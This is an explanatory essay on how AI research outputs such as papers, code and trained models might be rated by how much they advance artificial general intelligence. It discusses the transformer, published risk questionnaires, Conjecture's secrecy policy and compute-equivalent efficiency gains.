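# Rating AI papers, code and models by how much they advance artificial general intelligence

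## What it means to rate an output and not a system

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human beings at most cognitive work. Whoever builds it will draw on other people's research outputs, which are things a research group can share, such as published algorithms, public code, datasets, benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and trained models. A few outputs bring AGI much nearer, but most make little difference. There is no established scheme for telling them apart. Researchers have proposed some measures for this purpose. They devised others to answer different questions, such as why language models improve, and those measures need adapting before they can serve as ratings.

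Any such rating depends on the definition of AGI. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) compares nine definitions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attached five test tasks to his, one of which is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized a definition that covers only the cognitive tasks people can typically do. A paper on robot hands might therefore rate well under Marcus's definition but close to zero under Legg and Goertzel's.

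### Ratings of systems

Most AI risk assessment rates systems. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate each system on performance and generality. Their performance levels are Emerging (equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (the 90th), Exceptional (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everybody). They also classify each system as either narrow, meaning that it does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, or general. In 2023, they rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI" and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow.

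Companies that develop frontier models (the most capable models at a given date) use a second kind of system rating, the capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies, and nine of the policies include such thresholds. One of Anthropic's thresholds at the time was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. When a model crosses a threshold, the company's policy requires stronger security or stronger safeguards. Several policies also set a threshold for automating AI research, which affects the pace of the whole field, but the company still tests one model against it.

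With either tool, someone assesses what a finished model can do. Rating an output requires asking what it enables the rest of the field to do that other researchers could not have done without it.

### The transformer

The answers can be very different for the same piece of work. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a new design for translation software. Most leading translation systems at the time were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one position at a time and compute each internal state from the one before. A computer running such a network can't start on the twentieth word until it has finished the nineteenth, even if it has idle processors. For each position, the transformer instead weights the other positions by their relevance and takes a weighted sum. In training it can do this for all positions at once, so the number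 of sequential steps within a layer doesn't grow with the length of the sentence.

The main results were about translation. On a standard English-to-German test, the larger model scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, which was more than 2 points above the best earlier system. It was trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors and used less computation than its strongest rivals. A safety assessor would have found little to worry about. Morris and colleagues cite a sign-reading translation app as an example of AI as a mere tool, and the risks they attach to such tools are over-reliance and the disruption of established industries.

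The translator of 2017 was harmless as a system, but it was probably among the most consequential outputs of its decade because more general models built on its architecture. Less than two years later, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes as a large transformer-based language model. Its developers trained it only to predict the next word of text from the internet, but it could also answer questions, summarise and translate in a rudimentary way, without training for any of those tasks. ChatGPT and the general models that came after it descend from the same design.

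A careful reader in 2017 had some clues. Vaswani and colleagues also tested their network on parsing, which means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, and it did surprisingly well with hardly any tuning. They said they planned to try other kinds of input, and they released their code. But nothing in the results pointed to a chatbot, and it is easy to exaggerate in hindsight how obvious the clues were.

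Hindsight can also mislead by crediting the paper with everything that came after it. A rating should capture an output's counterfactual contribution, the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. "Attention Is All You Need" cites three other recent designs (the Extended Neural GPU, ByteNet and ConvS2S) that also aimed to reduce sequential computation. It also cites earlier work by other groups that used self-attention, the transformer's central mechanism, for reading comprehension and summarisation. Something like the transformer might well have come from elsewhere before long. If so, the paper brought a whole line of models forward by some months or years, which is a large contribution but smaller than the full value of those models.

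A system can also rate high on the grid while doing little to advance AGI. The chess program Stockfish is in the top row, as a superhuman but narrow system, yet a developer of general models would probably gain little from a stronger version. An output advances AGI by improving general capabilities, the abilities that raise performance across many tasks, and a program can become arbitrarily good at one game without improving them.

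### Kinds of output, and how they advance the field

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, lists the main outputs as papers, code, datasets and trained models. These save the next developer different amounts of work. A paper supplies an idea and some evidence that it works, but the reader still has to write the software and pay for the training. With the code, the reader doesn't have to write the software but still has to pay for compute, the amount of calculation that training or running a model takes. For large models, Shevlane estimates that this takes many weeks and thousands of dollars or more. With a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, the developer doesn't have to write the software or pay for the training. A dataset helps people who want to train a model, which may be why Google and Facebook have kept some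 of theirs private.

One project can produce several outputs that deserve different ratings. In February 2019 OpenAI published a technical paper on GPT-2, along with a much smaller version of the model and the code for sampling text from it. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights.

An output can advance AGI by three routes. The most obvious is that other developers adopt the method or build on the model, as OpenAI did with the transformer. An output can also draw in people and money, because a visible success persuades students, companies and investors that a line of work is worth pursuing. In the post explaining why it was withholding GPT-2, OpenAI also told readers excited by such models that it was hiring. Finally, an output can speed up research itself. A very modest early example is Deep TabNine, a tool that completes code as programmers type, including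 programmers who write AI software. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, lists it among the model's first applications.

A researcher could use a rating to choose between projects, and a laboratory could use one to decide whether to publish a result, keep it private or share it with a few partners. A funder could use it to avoid paying for acceleration by accident. A regulator would need one before writing any rule that treats some research differently because of its effect on the field. All of them must decide early, because nobody can recall an output after its release. Shevlane observes that researchers who publish a conference paper can demand only a citation from those who use their ideas. Weights can leak even when a developer tries to release a model gradually. *The Gradient of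 Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and that the weights leaked twelve days later.

### Where the concern comes from

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), sets out the worry that openness, meaning releasing source code and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas, may speed up AI development and leave less time to work out how to control very capable systems. Openness does not speed up safety research to match, because safety researchers would mostly have shared their work anyway. It also narrows the gap between competitors. If everyone has the same algorithms, a developer in the lead cannot stop for, say, six months to build a control mechanism without losing the lead to someone less careful, and cannot accept a safe design that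 runs slower than an unsafe one. A draft of Bostrom's paper was circulating a year earlier, when Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness among themselves as well as with outsiders.

Bostrom gave more weight to extra openness tightening the race than to its effect on the speed of progress, which he expected to be modest at most. He also saw a case for faster progress. Almost 1% of people die each year, so those who care mainly about people alive now have reason to want advanced AI sooner if they expect it to save lives. For those who weigh all future generations equally, he found the effect of faster progress uncertain. A rating of how far an output advances AGI can't settle whether faster progress is good, but it provides one of the quantities needed to debate the question.

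The public argument over publication in 2019 was instead about misuse. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2, with its 1.5 billion parameters (weights), because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It chose a staged release, publishing four sizes of the model over nine months and watching for abuse in between. Solaiman and colleagues reported minimal evidence of misuse during that time. They also reported that students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University had independently replicated the model, and that one group had published its copy.

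Withholding GPT-2's finished weights was a natural choice for someone worried about misuse, but it looks rather odd if the worry is acceleration. GPT-2 was a direct scale-up of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters and ten times the data, and the most useful thing another laboratory could learn from it was that scaling up in this way works. OpenAI announced that on the first day. It also said that nobody could control research of this kind "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole". OpenAI presented this as a difficulty for anyone who wanted controls, but for someone concerned about the overall pace, slowing progress would be the purpose of the controls.

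Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), also writing about misuse in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, attributed disagreements over publication to different beliefs about the risks on each side, whether restricting release works at all if another group will soon publish the same thing, and how soon far more dangerous systems will arrive. They suggested that researchers could assess risk at the start of a project, as medical researchers do before ethics boards, but conceded that this is hard because so much AI research develops very general capabilities that people can use for many purposes. Someone assessing misuse has to guess those purposes one by one. Rating progress towards AGI doesn't require this, because the generality itself is what the assessor measures, but it is hardly easier.

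### What a usable rating needs

A rating needs a defined quantity. "Progress" is too vague, and most of the numbers that papers report measure something narrower, such as a two-point BLEU gain, which is an advance in translation. How to measure generality is unsettled even for finished systems. Morris and colleagues proposed levels of AGI without a benchmark, and they left undecided which tasks should count towards generality and what share of them a system must pass. Anyone who wants to measure a contribution to general capabilities faces the same problems.

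The quantity then needs a unit for comparing different kinds of output, such as a dataset and an algorithm. The unit could be the number of months by which an output brings AGI forward, or a multiple of compute. A rough ranking may be enough for a researcher choosing between two projects, but not for a laboratory that wants to weigh the acceleration a paper causes against the good it does, because ranks cannot be added or subtracted.

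There must also be a baseline. Put as simply as possible,

contribution = (state of the field with the output) − (state of the field without it),

and most of the difficulty sits in the second term, which nobody observes. Suppose that a laboratory publishes a method which another group would have published six months later. Its contribution is then six months' earlier use of the method, together with whatever follows from the head start. OpenAI made a judgement of this kind in May 2019, when it released the second-smallest GPT-2 partly on the ground that many others could already train something similar.

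The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A researcher choosing a project should compare the finished work with whatever she would have done instead. A laboratory that already has a result compares sharing it with keeping it, and can use the result itself in either case. A funder has to guess whether somebody else would have paid for the work. The argument that another group would have published anyway is much weaker for a regulator, because a rule can bind that group too. Bostrom similarly thought that one developer's decision to be more open would plausibly speed up the field, but he could not tell whether a general rule of openness would speed it up or slow it down, since the rule might reduce the profits that pay for research.

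Finally, somebody has to make the estimate before release, and it is not obvious who can. Peer reviewers judge scientific merit. In 2020 NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, asked authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their papers. The statements were generally poor, by Shevlane's account, and researchers protested that the vast majority of papers had no societal significance of their own. The researchers who produce an output know it best, but their careers depend on publishing it, and they may not know what others will do with it. The eight researchers who developed the transformer were as well placed as anyone in 2017 to predict its uses, but the next steps listed in "Attention Is All You Need" were images, audio, video and a less sequential way of generating output.

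## Rating by questionnaire and by level

The easiest way to rate an output before its release is to ask the people who produced it. Two published questionnaires, one for safety papers and one for laboratories deciding what to publish, include questions about how far a piece of work advances AI in general. Neither produces a score, so using them as ratings takes some adaptation.

### The x-risk sheet

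*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposed the x-risk sheet, a form that researchers can attach to a safety paper. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. The sheet has fifteen questions: eight about how the work might make future AI systems safer, six about the balance between safety and general capabilities, and one for comments. Of the fifteen, eight are tick boxes and seven take a written answer.

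The questions about balance are there because a safety score can rise just because a model has become more capable in general. A researcher who wants an image classifier to flag unusual inputs better could find a method that improves only the flagging, or she could train a more accurate classifier, which would probably flag them better because it is better at most things. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's plot of models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the more accurate models tend to detect anomalies better. They call the gain in general capabilities a capabilities externality because it is a side effect of research with another aim.

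Of the six questions about balance, four are boxes to tick and two need a written answer. In one, the author explains how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. In the other, the author names a way the work could hasten general capabilities or existential risks.

- **General tasks.** Does the work advance progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually study? Better results in translation or image recognition would earn a tick. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat a tick as some evidence, though not decisive evidence, that the work does not improve the balance.
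- **General goals.** Does the work improve any of nineteen listed goals, or facilitate research towards them? The list runs from classification, efficiency and scalability to reasoning, planning and recursive self-improvement, and ends with "or similar capabilities". A tick counts in the same way as one for general tasks. This question also catches work that beats no benchmark itself but makes other people's research easier, such as a tool that cuts the cost of training.
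- **Correlation with general aptitude.** Among human beings, does general cognitive ability or educational attainment strongly predict the skill in question? If it does, training a model in that skill may partly amount to training it in general intelligence.
- **Safety via capabilities.** Does the safety benefit come along with, or as a consequence of, progress in other capabilities or in the study of AI? A tick suggests that the externalities are relatively high. Hendrycks and Mazeika think safety researchers can avoid this route because they already have plenty to work on, which is a matter of dispute.

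The question about aptitude is the most original of the four and perhaps the least reliable. People are the only general intelligences whose mix of abilities anyone has studied at length, so it makes some sense to start with them. But a machine can have one skill without the others that usually accompany it in people. Children who are quick at mental arithmetic probably tend to do well in other subjects too, while a pocket calculator can do only arithmetic, even though it does it better than any of them.

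The four boxes can be used as a rating, where more ticks give more reason to think that an output advances general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika did not propose adding up the ticks, though, and they warn on the form that no single answer is decisive.

### Two completed sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five published papers. One is *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which popularized adversarial training. An attacker can fool an image classifier by changing the pixels very slightly. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches within a fixed distance of each training image for the change that most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier learns from those worst cases. On the sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that this work helps safety because a future AI pursuing a flawed measure of what people want would exploit every flaw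 in it, much as an attacker would, so people need measures that can withstand attack.

On the balance between safety and capabilities, Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that the method lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training take considerably more computation. Playing devil's advocate, they add that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve the overall performance of language models. They still leave all four capability boxes blank, explaining in the comments that the gain for language models was a one-off with limited potential and was not part of this paper.

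They do tick a box in the first part of the sheet, for whether the approach strongly trades off against general capabilities or economic usefulness. They meant a tick there as a warning that developers may not adopt the method unless regulations require it. The tick is also relevant to a rating, because a method that makes models less accurate and more expensive has little to offer a developer trying to build AGI.

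A low rating for adversarial training seems right, but it is hard to accept that authors may leave out what other researchers did with their technique, which is one of the reasons given for the blanks. The same rule would have allowed the developers of the transformer to leave out GPT-2.

Another sheet covers *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, a paper that Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote with several colleagues. The paper introduced 25 text adventure games with actions labelled as moral or immoral, and a method for making game-playing agents behave better. To finish their experiments in a reasonable time, the team modified Hugging Face Transformers, a code library for running language models, to sample text from GPT-2 more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge on the sheet that this "contributes to general capabilities research", but they left the box for general goals blank, although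 efficiency is one of the nineteen general goals. They explain that the change was a minor part of the work and that other tools already gave similar speed-ups, so its marginal impact was low.

That is a fair argument about counterfactual contribution, but the question as worded is about whether the work facilitates such research at all. An assessor who takes the wording literally will tick the box, while one who considers what difference the work made will leave it blank, even if they agree on every fact about the paper. The examples include only one completed sheet per paper, so they don't show how often two assessors would disagree.

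The devil's advocate question is similarly loose, because it covers both general capabilities and existential risks. For *Neural Cleanse*, a paper on finding hidden malicious behaviour in neural networks, the answer is that reliable detection might make armed forces trust AI more and so encourage them to use it in weapons. That may be a real danger, but it is irrelevant to how far the paper advances AGI. An author who would rather not discuss acceleration can always choose a different danger.

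### Ticks have no size

The greater weakness is that a tick doesn't show how large an advance is. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer in 2017, would have earned a tick for general tasks, because translation was a standard capabilities task, and another for general goals, because the design was more efficient and easier to scale than its rivals. A paper that raised the BLEU score by a tenth of a point through more careful tuning would have earned the same two ticks. A rating that can't separate these two papers is of little use to anyone deciding which results to hold back.

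The sheet might still work as a filter for papers worth a closer look. It can do this among safety papers, because some of them are narrow. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, another of the five examples, proves theorems about when an ideal decision-maker would try to gain power, and it is hard to see how they would help anyone train a better model. In machine learning at large, the filter would let almost everything through, because almost all papers in the field facilitate at least one of classification, generation, optimisation and supervised learning, which are all on the list of general goals.

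Elsewhere in their paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers report both how much a method improves its safety metric and how much it changes some correlate of general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet or reward in Atari games. These numbers would distinguish a method that adds ten points of accuracy from one that adds a tenth of a point. The sheet has no line for them, although an author could put them in the written answers. They would also measure the effect on one model, not on the field. A method that adds one point of accuracy might end up in every large model or in none, depending on how easily it combines with what developers already do.

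### The Catastrophic Risk Questionnaire

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) proposes the second questionnaire, which uses written answers instead of boxes and is meant for companies trying to build AGI. Before a major decision to publish research or share a model, the researchers involved would answer ten questions, and the company's leaders would read the answers, perhaps with advice from a review board.

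The opening questions are about harm. The researchers list the risks of the work, of its release and of the attention it might attract. They then imagine that the release has led to a catastrophe and describe what might have happened. If any of these stories is at least somewhat plausible, the company should consider other ways to release the work. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a catastrophe could be defined as an AI incident that kills 1,000 people or causes a billion dollars in economic losses.

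The next four questions are about the industry, and they are the ones that matter for a rating. The researchers consider whether the work speeds up the race towards powerful AI and how the public might react, including whether the work could feed unjustified hype. They also consider what would happen if every group released this kind of work, and how much the release would help incautious developers in particular. Together, the questions cover how others adopt a method and how a visible success attracts people and money. The question about every group releasing such work resembles the regulator's problem.

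The remaining questions cover the benefits of sharing, whether a partial release could achieve them, whether the company has consulted outsiders or looked for flaws in its own plan, and any other uncertainties. The researchers finish by proposing what to release, to whom, when, how and why, with measures against leaks.

In a follow-up to the acceleration question, the researchers imagine that they don't have the result and that another group has just released it. They consider whether this would change their thinking, make it easier for them to build AGI, or put pressure on them to move faster. If so, releasing the result themselves would probably have the same effect on their competitors.

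This test is easy to run because the company already has most of the information it needs. It knows what it has discovered, what is holding it up and what it plans to try next. To judge directly how much a result would help the rest of the field, it would have to know the same things about its competitors, which they keep to themselves. The reversal also supplies a baseline, because the researchers compare what they would do if they had the result with what they would do without it. It may also correct for familiarity. A finding that a team has worked with for a year can come to look obvious, but the same people would probably notice it at once if a rival announced it.

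The three parts of the follow-up can also have different answers. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the Chinchilla paper of 2022, on how to get the best language model from a fixed amount of training compute, may have increased the number of developers able to build powerful models. A company that trained such models and had not worked this out for itself would have had to say that the paper changed its thinking and made its work easier. Wasil and colleagues also say that ChatGPT appears to have increased acceleration and hype. A competitor with a similar model might have learned little from ChatGPT about how to build one, but it would have felt a good deal of pressure.

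The test asks the company to imagine itself as the reader, but the company may not represent the actual readers well. A leading laboratory might truthfully answer that a result would hardly help it, because it is already close to the same finding, while a developer two years behind would gain a great deal. The separate question about incautious developers partly makes up for this. The test also doesn't measure how soon somebody else would have published the same result, so it misses part of the counterfactual contribution.

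The answer also doesn't show how much the result would help. A company could fix this by asking its researchers how many months of work the result would have saved them, or how much compute they would have given up to have it. Wasil and colleagues don't suggest this. They leave estimates of how specific publications affect AI progress to future research, so whoever fills in the form has no reference cases for comparison. They expect restrictions on publishing to have only a small effect on when AGI arrives, and are more worried about competitive pressure.

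### Levels of secrecy

A scale with several levels would give more information than a checkbox and be easier to apply than a numerical score. Laboratories that handle microbes use such a scale, which has four biosafety levels. Each level requires a set of precautions, and the level depends largely on how dangerous the organism is. A similar scale for AI research would need levels of contribution to AGI and a rule for handling the work at each level.

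The *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) of Conjecture, an AI alignment company, has three levels and looks similar at first sight. It covers information that would bring AGI sooner if it spread. A project is *secret* if only people named on a written list may know about it. It is *private* if members of certain groups may know, such as the staff of Conjecture and of one other alignment organisation. It is *public* if anyone may know.

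These levels describe the size of a project's audience, not the size of its contribution. Conjecture makes a new project secret by default if it "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress", so a trick that trains networks 2% faster and a discovery that halves the cost of building AGI would both be secret. Anyone can also ask for a project to start as a secret, and the coordinator who oversees the policy has to justify a refusal. A secret label therefore shows little more than that somebody was worried. An outsider can learn slightly more from public status, because every member of a private project and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company must agree before it becomes public.

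Conjecture did not grade more finely, partly because its staff thought it was usually unclear beforehand which leaks would do little harm and which would do a great deal. They were also more concerned with how many people know a secret. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is about 21%. Even at 99% each, it is only 74%. This is a good argument for keeping the list of people who know a secret short, however important the secret is.

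The policy comes closest to measuring contribution in its five examples of information to protect, all of which concern training neural networks faster. Three are code, a technique, and a theory that leads to such techniques. The other two are the fact that Conjecture has used a published technique for faster training and the fact that it is interested in using one. Another developer would learn no new method from either fact, but might learn which of the many published methods is worth trying. A rating that counted only technical novelty would give no weight to either disclosure.

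When Conjecture published the policy, it promised to write better guidelines for assigning levels after a trial of some months. The version on its website, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), contains neither the promise nor the guidelines. The project's leader and the coordinator still decide the level, with a procedure to follow but very little help in judging how much a project would advance the field.

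### Authors as their own assessors

All these instruments rely on the people closest to the work, who have an interest in the outcome. A safety researcher who ticks the capability boxes weakens her claim to be doing safety research. A company team that reports a large acceleration may lose the chance to publish. Wasil and colleagues concede that researchers might complete their questionnaire as a formality or to rationalise a decision already made, and that a completed form could give a misleading sense of safety.

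Wasil and colleagues support the use of forms by citing the record of checklists in aviation and medicine. Reviews of medical checklists have found that staff who use them detect more safety risks, communicate better and lose fewer patients to complications. But a colleague can watch many of the steps on a surgical checklist being done, such as confirming the patient's identity, while nobody can confirm in this way that a paper will not accelerate AGI. Wasil and colleagues accept that risks from AGI are less straightforward, and that checklists seem to work best in organisations that already take safety seriously.

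Experience within machine learning is less encouraging, though it is only indirect evidence. The broader impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020 were generally poor. The conference published a checklist covering societal impacts the following year. Both dealt with effects on society. Authors who write badly about those effects might still judge well how useful a method would be to other researchers, which is much closer to their expertise.

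It is unclear how widely researchers have adopted either questionnaire, but there has been some funding for this kind of exercise. The organisers of the *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* offered $50,000 in awards to researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI and engaged with existing arguments. Such a prize could make the problem of self-interest worse by rewarding people for finding a connection with safety. But many researchers would make such claims anyway, in conversation or in grant applications, where critics can't examine them. Readers can dispute a written answer and compare it with the rest of the paper. The comparison is useful because authors have an incentive to present a method as general and efficient in the abstract but as narrow on the form.

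Nobody seems to have checked such judgements against events. In *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a project proposal posted online, a researcher describes giving up ambitious capabilities projects out of concern about their effects, and each time seeing someone else carry out the same idea soon afterwards. This might mean that most individual contributions are small, because another group is nearly always close behind. People who want to carry on with their research might also tend to remember such cases, and the same researcher suspects that current attitudes are partly due to motivated reasoning and groupthink. A laboratory could check its staff's judgements by having them write down, before each release, how long they expect other groups to take to reach the same result, and later comparing those estimates with what happened.

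## Rating a method by the compute it saves

Measuring a method by the compute it saves shows the size of an advance, which a tick on a questionnaire does not. If a new training method lets a developer reach the same performance with half the compute, it helps that developer as much as doubling its compute would. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow, without the method, to bring the same improvement. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, credit the concept to a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues on techniques that improve a model after its main training. Researchers have since used it mainly to explain why language models get better. Using it to rate papers and code requires some adaptation, but less than most measures would, because it can already be applied to one method at a time.

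Suppose a method reaches the same performance with 20% less compute. It needs only 0.8 times the old amount, so its gain is 1/0.8 = 1.25. A method that halves the compute has a gain of 2, and one that makes no difference has a gain of 1. Effective compute is the physical compute multiplied by the gain. With a gain of 1.25, 100 units of physical compute give the performance that would have taken 125 units before.

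### How to measure a gain

A researcher trains a series of models of increasing size with the usual method, then a second series that differs only in using the new method. After each run she records the compute used and the model's loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. She fits a curve of loss against compute to each series, picks a level of loss, and finds the compute at which each curve reaches it. The gain is the old method's compute divided by the new method's. She can use a benchmark score instead of loss, although scores are noisier.

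The curves usually have the form

L = E + A·C^(−α),

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and A and α are constants that she fits to the data. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute would remove because text is partly unpredictable. If the old method reaches a loss of L₀ and the new one reaches L₁ with the same compute, the gain is

((L₀ − E) / (L₁ − E))^(1/α).

Because α is small, slight differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) fitted an exponent of 0.093 for a modern transformer. With that exponent, removing 1% of the reducible loss (the part above E) gives a gain of about 1.11, and removing 5% gives a gain of about 1.7.

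Several papers from 2026 rate a single innovation this way, and all of them modify the same part of the transformer. Normally, each layer adds its output to a running total that it passes to the next layer. Attention residuals replace this total with a weighted sum of the earlier layers' outputs, and calculate new weights for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) reports gains of 1.3, 1.8 and 1.7 for a variant of this method in models with 100 million, 350 million and one billion parameters. Those figures account for the extra calculation the method requires, which is about 1%. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) makes the running total wider than the layers that work on it, and reports a gain of 1.30 at a loss of 3.00.

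*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) is more informative because it also tests rival methods. Averaged over four model sizes, its own variant has a gain of 1.58 over the ordinary transformer, compared with 1.35 for plain attention residuals. A developer who already uses attention residuals would therefore gain only about 1.58/1.35 = 1.17 by switching. The 1.17 figure is a better measure of the variant's counterfactual contribution, though even it may be an overstatement because so many groups are working on the same component.

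The developers of a method usually measure its gain themselves, and even honest developers can overstate it by tuning their own method more carefully than the baseline. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's weights during training. Earlier papers had claimed that some optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. When Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer rigorously, including AdamW, the advantages were smaller than claimed. They also found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse before the end of a run, so a researcher who stops early to save money may pick the worse one.

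### Rating innovations one at a time

The best-known estimate of the transformer's efficiency gain comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which uses published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The data cover each model's number of parameters, amount of training text, and loss on standard texts such as Wikipedia articles. Ho and colleagues fitted a curve in which efficiency improves steadily with publication date and transformers can have a proportionally lower loss than other models. In the fit, the transformers' loss was 4.6% lower, which corresponds to a 7.2-fold efficiency gain (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7). The paper estimates that this is about a fifth of the field's efficiency gains over nine years, measured on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress.

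Ho and colleagues also cite Hernandez and Brown's earlier finding that a transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a translation network from 2014. The two figures are compatible, since one compares the transformer with a single older network on a translation test and the other compares it with a mixture of designs on general text. But anyone rating "Attention Is All You Need" would have to choose between them. Ho and colleagues say that their statistical model cannot give reliable estimates for specific innovations, and that experiments are better suited to this.

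Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. SwiGLU, a newer version of the simple function that a network applies between its larger calculations, had a gain of 1.17. Rotary encoding, a way of encoding each word's position in the text, had a gain of 1.44 over the scheme in the original transformer. Rescaling the numbers before each layer, rather than after it, had a gain of 1.87. AdamW had a gain of 1.67 over SGD, an older, simpler optimizer. Different schedules for slowing down the learning made a difference of less than 5%.

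These innovations would all have received the same ticks as the transformer on the x-risk sheet. The compute-equivalent gain is a much better measure because it ranks them and separates them from the transformer.

Improvements that developers add after a model's main training can have higher gains. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that Davidson and colleagues usually found gains of 5 to 30 for individual techniques of this kind. Their figures are rough calculations from benchmark scores, which measure performance at particular tasks, while the transformer's gain of 7.2 is for predicting text in general. A prompting technique with a gain of 10 therefore doesn't necessarily matter more than the transformer.

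### Gains that change with scale

Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function of compute. If a model trained with the old method and compute C performs as well as one trained with the new method and compute C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain at that scale. When both methods have the same scaling exponent, f is constant, so the gain measured in a small experiment also holds for a large model. When the new method has a larger exponent, the gain grows with compute.

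Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's gain over the LSTM, the type of recurrent network that most language models used before 2017, grows with compute. They fitted exponents of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, which imply that the gain is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is compute. The gain therefore nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. At a level of loss that very small models can reach, the modern transformer had a gain of 7.9 over the LSTM. The gain was 29 at a harder level and about 77 at the computing budgets of 2017. Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023, they estimated a gain of 352 for the early transformer alone.

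The transformer therefore has no single rating. An assessor with a few small models in 2017 would have noticed that it was exceptional but underestimated its eventual value many times over. Sanderson and colleagues point out that a method of this kind can even make small models worse and still give large benefits when developers use more compute. A laboratory that screened its papers with small tests would release such a method without further review.

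Tests on small models can also overstate how much compute a method saves in larger ones. The fastest optimizers tested by Wen and colleagues had a gain of 1.4 over AdamW in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 in models with 1.2 billion. If that trend continues, they could save almost no compute at the frontier, although 1.2 billion parameters is too few to be sure. Ho and colleagues expected the gains from certain tokenizers, the programs that cut text into pieces for a model, to shrink with scale too.

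Researchers could address much of this by reporting the gain at three or more scales and whether it grows or shrinks with scale. The figures of 1.3, 1.8 and 1.7 for multi-head attention residuals show that the gain does not fade quickly, but not whether it is still growing at a billion parameters or has levelled off. A method that needs scale is also more useful to some developers than to others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, a published method could do nothing for AGI in the year it appears but a good deal several years later.

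### Gains that do not multiply

Two methods with gains of 2 and 3 may give a gain of less than 6 when used together. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components of their modern transformer at once, and efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, not the 3.55 predicted by multiplying the individual gains. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the measured gain was 7.9, while the product of the individual gains was 21.7.

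Their explanation is that components suit one another. An engine from the 1910s would probably perform worse in a modern car than in its original one, because the parts around it wouldn't fit it. Anyone who swapped old parts into the modern car one at a time would overestimate the importance of each part replaced. Likewise, if a laboratory rated every paper by removing its method from the latest model, the ratings would add up to more progress than there had been.

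Ho and colleagues faced a related problem when they divided progress between compute and algorithms. They used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have been introduced, so that the shares add up to the total. An assessor could divide credit among papers in the same way, but the work grows quickly, since even four components can be combined in sixteen ways.

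Improving data and recipe together also gives a smaller gain than the product of their separate gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with the best-documented public recipe and the main public dataset of each year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, the newest dataset had a gain of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest recipe had a gain of 3.7. Multiplying these gives 44, but when they changed both together, efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year, or only about 15 over the six years.

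### How fast the whole field improves

Whether a gain of 1.25 is large depends on how quickly the field becomes more efficient without it. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, the gain equals about a fifth of a year's progress, and if it grows 60-fold, about a twentieth. Both rates appear in serious work from the past few years.

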